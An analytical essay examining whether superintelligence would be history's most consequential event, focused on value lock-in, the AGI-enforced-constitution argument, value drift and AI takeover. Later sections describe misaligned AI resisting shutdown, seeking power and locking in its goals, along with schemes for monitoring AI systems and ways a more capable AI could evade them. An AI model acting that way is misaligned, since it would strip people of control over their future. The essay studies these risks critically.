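# Would superintelligence be the most consequential event in human history? The arguments about lock-in and the long-run future

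## What the claim says and where it came from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is hypothetical, and experts disagree about when, or whether, anyone will build it. Many writers on advanced AI hold that building it would matter more than any other event in human history, because it could determine the course of civilisation for millions of years. The claim is about sixty years old and has changed a good deal in that time. People who make it in nearly the same words can mean quite different things.

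Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so superintelligence is some way beyond it. Most writers picture AGI leading to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Technological maturity is the hypothetical point when civilisation has invented all major technologies, so no new invention can upset the existing order.

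In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and that once formed it might last forever.

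### From the ultraintelligent machine to lock-in

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought the hard part of building an intelligent machine was reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, and an "explosive development in science" would follow. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would decide to connect themselves together. He called this a possible route to world government, and it would effectively create a singleton. He guessed that all of this would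 happen in 1978.

The better-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations sometimes drop that condition. Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. Someone had put the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the machine. He was unsure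 whether that value would be positive or negative, since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

Good expected the machine within the twentieth century. Both of his dates have passed, which counts against his timing but does not bear on his claim about what would follow if somebody built one.

Good wrote that the machine would transform society in an unimaginable way, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made that transformation the focus of *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He compared it to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. Vinge thought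 Good had avoided the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used the term "Singularity" for a point past which existing models of the world fail. This is a claim about prediction, and it could be true even if nothing became permanent afterwards. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it online with Vinge, and Finney opened by asking whether people could understand posthumans any better than insects understand people. Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part, and he and Bostrom did the most to turn the claim into one about permanence.

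The philosopher William MacAskill calls their position the Value Lock-In view in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). As he reconstructs it, someone builds an AI agent that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself. Perhaps within days or weeks, it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It can then do as it likes with humanity and every resource in the accessible universe, unless its makers have aligned it, in which case human preferences decide. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the fullest statement of the view. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, and that its goals would then determine how all those resources get used. In the preface, he called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will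 ever face".

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky thought the outcome was fixed in advance. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, said it aimed to work out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good, and that trying would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. It worried that machines might compete, without malice, for scarce resources that people need to survive. The argument about lock-in depends on the outcome being open, because an event can't settle something that was already fixed.

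Separately, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that people now live at its "hinge". In the passages that MacAskill collects, Parfit based this on the speed of scientific change and the chance that humanity, if it survives, will spread through the galaxy. His claim is about a period, so it could be true even if superintelligence played no part.

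### Three things "most consequential" can mean

Good and Vinge were mostly thinking of how much people's lives would change. By that measure, the most consequential event is the one that changes work, health, power and daily life the most. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were thinking of the long-run future, so for them the most consequential event is the one that determines most of how the rest of history goes.

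One practical measure is the influentialness of a time, which MacAskill defines as the expected good a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources at that time rather than investing it. He developed the concept to address whether altruists should give now or later. Money invested at a 5% real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending beats waiting only when the opportunities are exceptional. MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time.

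A single event can rank very differently on the three measures. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. Suppose, to fill in his example, that the opportunity is a choice between leading the band north and leading it south. No event in history does more to settle the long-run future than that choice. Yet it barely changes how people live, because the band hunts and gathers the next day much as before. It is also not a good time to spend resources on improving the future, because the expected good depends on what a person is in a position to know. MacAskill calls such a time "pivotal" but denies that it is influential.

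Superintelligence could also be more consequential in one sense than in another. It might transform medicine and work within a decade but leave every later generation free to reorganise the world, in which case it would rank high for changing lives and much lower for settling the future. Or it might settle the future when nobody understood enough to steer it. Critics and defenders of the claim talk past each other when one side means the pace of change and the other means permanence.

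The word "most" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the most consequential event so far or the most consequential there will ever be. The first claim can be assessed by comparing superintelligence with agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and other past events that historians can study. The second is stronger, because it requires ruling out rivals in a future that may last far longer than the past has. Bostrom makes this stronger claim in his remark about the last challenge.

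Permanence connects the two. If superintelligence fixed the important features of the future for good, no later event could settle anything of comparable importance, and the stronger claim would need little further argument. If it fixed them for ten thousand years, some later event could easily matter more. Permanence supports the claim less if consequence is measured by changes in how people live, because life could still change enormously under a fixed set of ruling values.

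### Defining lock-in

This kind of settling is usually called lock-in. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), used the word for a situation in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Later authors have given two reasons for dropping this definition.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman object that "impossible to change" makes sense only once one has said who is trying to change what, which is often hard to say. For example, if a government is staffed by AI officials whose designers made them dislike a certain reform, it is unclear whether those officials are unable to pass it or just unwilling. MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and makes the related point that the central cases include rulers who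 could change course at any time but will instead keep shaping society the same way indefinitely.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locking in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. Suppose that ten forms of world government each have a 10% chance of prevailing in the end, and that after some treaty one of them has a 95% chance. The form of government locked in at the treaty, even if that government takes another century to appear, because the definition concerns the long-run outcome.

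The paper defines uncertainty from the viewpoint of a hypothetical, hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, and who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. This helps explain how the same event could bring about both Vinge's Singularity, which makes the future unreadable to the people who live before it, and lock-in, which makes the future more predictable. The observer could predict a future that those people could not.

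Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about global value lock-in, or value lock-in for short. Powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors count this as lock-in even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts for millions of years or more and makes a large difference to the value of the long-run future.

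MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in available, but he thinks the word itself misleads, since it suggests a cell with no door. Nor will it do to call a society locked in when its present state very probably persists. He asks what would follow if either the United States or China became the dominant world power after someone built aligned superintelligence. The system of government might change dramatically over time in both cases, and which country had won could still affect the expected value of the future over the long run. There is also no sharp line at which a fall in uncertainty becomes "significant". He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, for effects that meet three conditions:

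- they could easily not have occurred, had history gone differently;
- in expectation, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that is long;
- they predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

Whether a case counts as lock-in can depend on the definition. For example, an immortal dictator might take over the whole world after a close struggle, able to abdicate at any time but almost certain never to do so. By Ord's wording, it is unclear whether anything has locked in, because one person can change everything at will. By the definition of Finnveden and his colleagues, the dictator's values locked in at the victory, when the range of likely futures narrowed sharply. MacAskill's conditions also count this as lock-in, but only if a well-placed observer would have grounds to think that the dictator's victory made the future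 better or worse. If the losing side had held the same values, the outcome of the struggle would have made little difference, however permanent the regime.

Lock-in is not bad by definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count the lock-in of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe, but they also think people might want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from locking in later. An institution could be stable against everything except changes its members endorse, such as those made through voting or moral reflection. Finnveden et al. admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make someone's current best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument. This is a weakness, because many people would fear the rash decision and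 welcome the considered view.

Their examples of lock-in also include human extinction. In another case they mention, nobody is in charge, and independent groups send waves of settlers into space in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

MacAskill complicates even extinction, which looks like the clearest case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. Even if all life on Earth died, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe at some point. He presents both estimates as guesses. If they are close to right, human extinction mainly affects who occupies this region of space, and has much less effect on whether anyone does. The same is true of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own gain lasting control over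 humanity, because those systems would probably go on to build a civilisation. To call that a long-run disaster, one has to judge their civilisation worse than a human one.

### The argument in five premises

Earlier statements of the case do not make the full claim. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) examined three propositions: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Someone could accept all three and still deny that superintelligence would be the most consequential event in history, because the propositions include no comparison with other events and do not cover how long the benefits would last. The argument from lock-in needs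 five premises.

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence makes it possible to settle important features of the future for a very long time.
3. Someone, or something, will use that possibility.
4. The outcomes that could result differ greatly in value.
5. No other event, past or future, settles as much.

The claim is that superintelligence would be the most consequential event in human history if someone built it, so a person who expects it in five hundred years, or never, can still agree. Whether someone will build it matters only to people deciding what to do.

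Whether a settlement could last is an engineering question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their case that it could on AI of roughly human level (AGI), and they remark that superintelligence does not seem important to the argument. If they are right, the most consequential event could be the arrival of AGI rather than superintelligence. A defender of the claim can reply that AGI would lead to superintelligence so quickly that historians would treat the two as one event, but that assumes an intelligence explosion.

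Even if people could settle the future, they might not choose to. Finnveden and his co-authors allow that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals its own founders could never revise. MacAskill expects more people to want this, because continued power helps people protect whatever they value, and rulers who could live indefinitely would want to keep their position out of self-interest. The words "or something" in the premise cover AI takeover, in which humans would no longer make the choice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also find it plausible that the world's values would stabilise by default, without anyone choosing this, if we had technological maturity, human immortality and AI alignment that took few resources. This assumes that AI systems are equally effective whatever their final goals.

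Even if the future does get settled, it would hardly matter which way if moral reflection or competition for survival drove every civilisation to the same destination. MacAskill responds to people who believe that AI takeover would be bad in the long run but that nobody can compare one human future with another. He argues that they already accept that civilisations can differ in value and that people can judge the difference, so they need a reason not to compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. One possible reason is that human futures resemble each other far more than any of them resembles a future under AI control. MacAskill grants that this may be so, but still thinks that human futures probably vary dramatically in value. His reply identifies an inconsistency in one kind of scepticism, but it doesn't measure how much human futures differ in value.

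The comparative premise is the most open to challenge of the five, because earlier or later events might be more consequential than superintelligence. MacAskill thinks it possible that the American founders have already steered the long-run future. If the United States builds superintelligence first, and AI systems then enforce a world order based on liberal ideas from its constitution, some of the credit belongs to the founders' work in 1787. If every event that superintelligence depended on gets credit in this way, back to the origin of life, the earliest will always rank first and the question becomes uninteresting. Defining consequence by how much an event reduces uncertainty avoids this result, because an event then gets credit only for the possibilities it closed. Among later events, Finnveden and his colleagues think an encounter with a more powerful alien civilisation is the most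 likely to upset an otherwise locked-in world.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, with most of the fall coming from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a rough personal estimate, and it covers everything that happens in the century, including superintelligence. If civilisation lasts for millions of centuries, a third would be a very large share for one of them, but it would leave two thirds of the variance in place. Someone who accepts the figure could call superintelligence the most consequential event there will ever be and still think most of the long-run future remains open after it.

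## The engineering argument that values could be kept unchanged for millions of years

Until recently, the claim that a society could stay fixed for millions of years had little technical support. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. He still thought a mostly digital society could be stable for billions of years, because anyone who wanted stability could keep several copies of everything important and roll back any change.

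*AGI and Lock-in* makes that argument in detail. It is partly based on an unfinished report by Riedel. Finnveden was the lead author, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas. They posted it in October 2022, a year before Forethought released it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI would let people preserve very detailed specifications of values without losing any information, and build institutions that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them or the values themselves require them to stop. They also claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

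These are claims about what people could build. The authors say little about how likely anyone is to build it. Whether anyone would want to, or could gain enough power to do so, is a political question. The argument requires only AGI, not superintelligence, although the authors allow that developing AI with the right stabilising properties might take some time after AGI arrives.

MacAskill illustrates the argument with a constitution. Suppose that after AGI arrives, a single country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily, and its leaders want their constitution to last indefinitely. They could do four things:

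1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country directly. Or the leaders could have every military and police robot designed to obey the constitution, to stop anyone building disloyal robots, and to consult the AGI when a clause is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several places.
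4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the enforcing still have their original goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

### Storing values in minds

The ghosts matter because texts are a poor way to store values. The people who wrote the Bible have had far more influence than people who lived before writing, but nobody can now work out what they would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates, because they didn't write down enough of their views. Constitutions have the same defect, which is why judges disagree about them.

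Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing values in whole minds instead. An AGI could spend a long time discussing with the constitution's drafters how each clause should apply in many different edge cases. It could learn the document's purpose as well as its wording, and it could keep a huge amount of data about the drafters to predict what they would have thought about situations they never considered.

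Another option is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain as software. This would transfer human goals very precisely, but people partly want things for themselves, so two copies could conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Humans also change their values for many unnecessary reasons. The authors therefore focus on newly designed AGI, which they also expect to come first.

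Some values can't be locked in even with perfect storage. For example, a constitution might require a new convention every twenty years, with the power to change anything. Its guardians could preserve that requirement, but they could not also preserve what any convention decided.

### Keeping the data intact

Digital data can be corrupted in storage. The basic remedy is to keep several copies and repair them by majority vote. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in any year, independently of the others, and a program resets every copy to the majority value once a year. With 11 copies, the repair fails only if at least six flip in the same year. There are 462 ways to pick six copies out of 11, and the probability that exactly those six flip is 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵. Including the tiny chance that more than six flip, the total probability of failure is about 4.4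 in 10 billion per year.

| Copies | Chance of failure per year | Chance of failure within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | almost certain |
| 7 | 3.4 in 10 million | 29% |
| 11 | 4.4 in 10 billion | 0.04% |
| 21 | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 3 in 100 billion |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the yearly risk by a factor of nearly 30, so a modest amount of storage is enough to preserve values for a very long time.

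These figures are for one bit, and a mind would need many, but real hardware has an error rate far below 1% a year. The economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would need to survive a billion years. Finnveden calculated this using an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. A single copy of a bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With three copies and a daily majority vote, any particular bit would almost certainly survive, but the petabyte would probably still contain about a million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

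That protects against stray bit flips but not against an earthquake that destroys the drive. So Finnveden also spread the data across five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and assumed that somebody notices and restores any lost data within a day. The chance that at least one site has the data at all times for a billion years is then about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The scheme also needs a functioning civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware, because a drive that nobody maintains will eventually lose its magnetism, however the data is encoded.

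Trammell wondered whether using 96% of a civilisation's storage for backups would put it at a disadvantage against rivals. Even a civilisation without rivals might accept some risk of value drift to get ten times the usable storage. Finnveden replied that protecting everything this way would take a lot of resources, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little. In MacAskill's example, the crucial file is the original AGI. A civilisation with vast resources might not mind using them to protect everything.

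Majority voting is also wasteful. The noisy-channel theorem, a standard result in information theory, implies that for sufficiently long messages, the right code can make the chance of error as small as desired while lengthening the message by only a small constant factor. The best codes in use today come close to the efficiency the theorem allows.

Computing without errors is harder than storing data without errors, because a mistake at one step can spread to later ones. The simplest fix is to run each part of the computation several times on different hardware and pass on the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially as the amount of hardware rises, so a longer computation needs only slightly more redundancy. With error correction, a computation of w operations needs on the order of w log w operations. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles the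 redundancy required.

This assumes that the computer works with discrete numbers, as nearly all AI systems do today, and that errors are independent. The second assumption is less likely to hold. It is reasonable for random faults in individual memory cells, but a meteor that hits a computer affects every bit in it at once. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that corrupts every copy in the same way, such as a bug in the repair program. The values then have at most a 37% chance of lasting a million years unchanged, whether there are 11 copies or 11,000.

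The remedy is to give the copies as few common causes of failure as possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would spread them across the Earth and eventually across space. They point out that large failures also tend to be easy to notice, because somebody sees the earthquake or the system stops working, and the institution can then replace the lost copy. The remaining threats are global catastrophes and deliberate attacks, which could destroy every copy at once. Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent lock-in, accepts this part of the argument and says nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction properties of digital minds since the paper introduced them.

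### Staffing the institution with AI

A perfectly preserved constitution has no effect unless someone enforces it. Human officials usually have goals besides their institution's, such as their own survival and status. AGI would let an institution automate every task it needs to survive, including commanding the army, producing energy and running the administration.

This requires AI systems that are aligned well enough to further the institution's goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated person would, and that act badly only by accident. An AGI that enforces the constitution could misjudge a budget and still meet this standard, but not if it secretly worked to bring the constitution down. Accidents rarely destroy an institution that has backups of everything, so the authors think such AI systems would be exceptionally unlikely to destabilise it.

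Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably. "AGI and Lock-In" acknowledges that people currently understand less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people, but suggests that enough time and effort would probably reverse this. Designers could build AI systems that care about a single goal more exclusively than humans do, test them in simulated emergencies, and perhaps read their thoughts directly.

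One objection is that alignment may never be good enough to keep institutions stable. The authors reply that if people keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving alignment, humanity could permanently lose control to them. The alternative to stable institutions would then probably be rule by misaligned AI rather than human politics as usual.

I don't think this reply rescues the whole argument. It depends on people continuing to build such systems. It also supports only a weaker kind of lock-in, because a takeover would settle that humans are no longer in charge but not what replaces them. AI systems that humans failed to align might have trouble aligning their own successors, in which case their values could keep changing for a long time.

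The philosopher Michael Plant noticed an apparent inconsistency. People who worry about value lock-in assume alignment will work, while those who expect AI to destroy humanity assume it won't. Finnveden answered that many of the pessimists also think alignment is possible in principle. He quoted Yudkowsky, who thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky worries that they will have to get it right on the first critical try, without the textbook. Someone can therefore consistently think that the AGI-enforced constitution is feasible and that the first attempt to build one would end in disaster.

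### Whether the values would drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the storage and defence parts of their argument solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible, specific objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

But preserving data does not preserve how a mind interprets it. Suppose the constitution gives every citizen one vote, and a few centuries later people can copy their minds. Does each copy get a vote? Even with every bit intact, the stored AGI might be unable to answer until someone explains what mind-copying is and how it has changed society, and its answer could depend on the explanation.

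How serious this is depends on how AGI represents its goals. If the goals are stored in a separate file that learning doesn't change, protecting the file is enough. Jim Buhler, another commenter, pointed out that lock-in would then seem to be the default, with no need for a special institution. Finnveden agreed that a separate file would make most of the paper's precautions against drift irrelevant. But humans seem to store their values as a tangle of intuitions, heuristics and habits of thought, and if AGI does too, new experiences could occasionally change its goals.

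The authors propose several precautions for that case. An institution could reset AI systems to a well-tested state as often as their jobs allow. Where a job requires long experience, systems that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a new design, while copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject checked each idea before anyone used it. The supervisors don't have to understand everything the engineer does, as long as they can stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

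For important decisions, the institution could revive many copies of the original AGI. Each copy would get a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and the copies could compare their conclusions. If, for example, their verdict on whether copied minds should get votes changed with the order of the arguments, the institution would know that something arbitrary was affecting the verdict. Majority votes could remove the remaining random errors, much as some militaries require two operators to launch a nuclear weapon.

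Some questions might still make the copies disagree, or make the originals think their better-informed successors had been corrupted. A sufficiently cautious institution could then pick a safe but mediocre option and stop its systems from considering the question again. It could go further and halt philosophy altogether, or halt technological and social change so that no new dilemmas come up. The authors think some combination of these measures would more likely than not practically eliminate internal drift. They warn that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be seriously wrong if AI systems have moral status, though that would not stop an unscrupulous ruler.

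The objection I find most serious comes from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. The civilisation fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems then finds a convincing argument for a new hedonium design that is supposedly twice as efficient. The argument exploits a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Everyone adopts it, so the civilisation abandons its values while believing it is serving them better.

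Majority voting helps little here because the copies share the flaw. The error-correction calculation assumed that copies make mistakes independently. If 21 copies of a mind all find the same bad argument convincing, they will all vote for the wrong answer. Changing the order of the evidence catches only mistakes that depend on the order. Supervisors built from the same original might be just as easy to fool.

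Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation that keeps thinking about its values can't be sure that its thinking is reliable. Still, he guessed that a competent civilisation aiming for the truth would probably find it, because it's hard to stay wrong forever with unlimited time, many dedicated people and open minds. For a civilisation that only wants to stay the same, he suggested being "unreasonably conservative". Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seems like a bad idea.

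Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably blocks the dangerous reasoning. He also doubted that a civilisation could stop doing philosophy while still developing technology, since working out how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. And he thought feasibility was the wrong question, because if the only way to lock in values destroys 99% of the potential value of the universe, that loss matters more than whether lock-in is possible.

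Dai's point about lost potential makes lock-in less attractive but no less consequential. A ruler who froze civilisation and wasted 99% of its potential would have made one of the most important decisions in history. His point about flawed arguments is a stronger objection, because it casts doubt on whether a civilisation could keep learning and growing for millions of years without its values changing. The objection is much weaker for a civilisation that stops learning. This is why the authors are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which is compatible with complete stagnation.

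Moral reflection might also lead every careful thinker to much the same values. The authors concede that their claim that many different values could be stabilised would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions.

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality would produce stable values. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software is immortal too but "consistently rots". He is also sceptical that AGI would keep its values in a separate module.

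Hanson's examples show that a long life isn't enough, which the paper accepts. They tell us less about an institution that deliberately tries to stay the same and has tools no city or firm has ever had, such as the ability to reload its founders. Software rot is a better comparison. An old program can stop working even when every bit of it is intact, because everything around it has changed. The AGI that enforces the constitution could become useless in the same way unless it learned about the new world, which would expose it to drift, or prevented the world from changing.

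For an AGI's values to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of irreversible drift has to stay below about 7 in 10 million. An institution could learn a lot about random drift by running a million copies of its AGI for a year, but it wouldn't learn whether the AGI would be swayed by a misleading argument that nobody will think of for another ten thousand years.

The institution could meet that standard gradually. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who have secured their position for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If each stage had a 99% chance of success, they would have about an 84% chance of completing 17 stages, which would take them past a million years. This requires the institution to get steadily better at preventing failure. A flaw that every stage inherits from the first would not become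 less likely over time.

### Disasters and rebels

If the institution keeps its values and already dominates the world, natural disasters look manageable. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that events large enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and that most of the danger comes from dust blocking the sun for a few years. An AI civilisation could prepare by using energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. In a few billion years, the Sun's expansion will end life on Earth, and the institution would have to move into space. It might not be able to leave if it had stopped technological progress too early.

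Human opponents are a different kind of threat because they plan. If AGI did all the essential work, the population could not bring down the institution by striking. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could watch for it. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AGI to watch each person all the time.

Using AI to watch one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year at 2022 prices. Renting eight advanced AI chips, whose combined speed the authors put at around that of a human brain or higher, cost about $10 an hour, and the world had only enough chips to run a few million systems of that size. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 100-fold fall would bring the cost below $900 a year, and the authors expect AGI to make society much richer, which would make the surveillance easier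 to afford.

They doubt that it would take so much surveillance. The institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons powerful enough to threaten it and from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. Because its army would consist of loyal machines, people couldn't overthrow it whatever they believed, so it might have to censor only ideas that could corrupt the machines.

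The paper gives cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about this part of the argument. A world that depends on one centralised system might be vulnerable to a hack that a more divided world would survive.

Other AI systems are also harder to watch than people. A loyal AGI might not understand what a much more capable disloyal one was doing, so the institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban AI more capable than its own. This complicates the claim that the argument doesn't need superintelligence. AGI may be enough to run a permanent institution, but only if nobody outside it has superintelligence.

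### Aliens and the end of resources

Even complete control of Earth would not protect the institution from an alien civilisation, which might already be more powerful at first contact. If defence is much easier than attack in space, each side might keep its existing territory, and the constitution would remain in force where it already applied. The outcome is unpredictable if attack is easier.

Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is out of the question. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models when this might happen. It assumes that some civilisations last a long time, visibly change the regions they occupy, and expand fast until they meet one another. Once they have filled the universe, there is no room for newcomers, so a civilisation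 that sees an empty sky must have arisen before the others reached it. This would explain why humanity appeared so early. The model has three parameters, which Hanson and his colleagues say they can each estimate to within about a factor of four. From these they calculate how long it will probably be until humans meet or see such aliens.

That calculation assumes expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this assumption. Searches have found no strong evidence of civilisations using energy on the scale of a galaxy, but machines could expand without being so conspicuous. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is nearby, and contact could come sooner than the searches alone suggest. The paper still accepts that Hanson's model limits how densely such civilisations can occupy space.

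This makes little difference to a claim about millions of years, because a constitution that lasted until contact a billion years from now would already have lasted several thousand times as long as our species has existed. It matters a great deal to a claim about trillions of years. An institution that survived that long might eventually be permanently safe from outside interference, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. It would be safe if it controlled all the galaxies in its group by then.

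Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They would put the probability that this is feasible at 20% or more. They are cautious because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for a few hundred years, so there may be physical events nobody has thought of. Even without surprises, the second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will run out, and the constitution would end when nothing was left to power the machines that enforce it.

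## Political and social routes by which the long-run future could be settled

Even with the ability to preserve a constitution for a million years, a person, group or AI system would first need the power to impose it. The things that usually end regimes, such as death, rebellion, conquest and new technology, would also have to stop ending them. This could happen through a seizure of power, or without anyone planning it, as people pursue ordinary goals with better tools.

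### AI takeover

In the best-known route, misaligned AI systems take control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. The fastest way might be to give everyone tumours and test drugs on them. People would object, so the system would have a reason to make sure they couldn't switch it off. A system with the goal of making paperclips would have much the same reason. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that survival, resources and power help with almost any final goal. Keeping the goal unchanged helps too, because a system that stopped pursuing paperclips would make fewer of them. An AI system that took over would therefore probably try to lock in its goals.

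Designers might prevent this by solving alignment, or by noticing the problem early enough to shut the system down. The system also might not try. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments don't give good enough reason to expect that it would.

He starts from a version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher. Carlsmith argues that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to deploy. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that will be an existential catastrophe.

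Thorstad disputes the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek enough of it to disempower humanity". Money would be useful to him, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise want power and still care what happened to people. So the argument requires a much stronger premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

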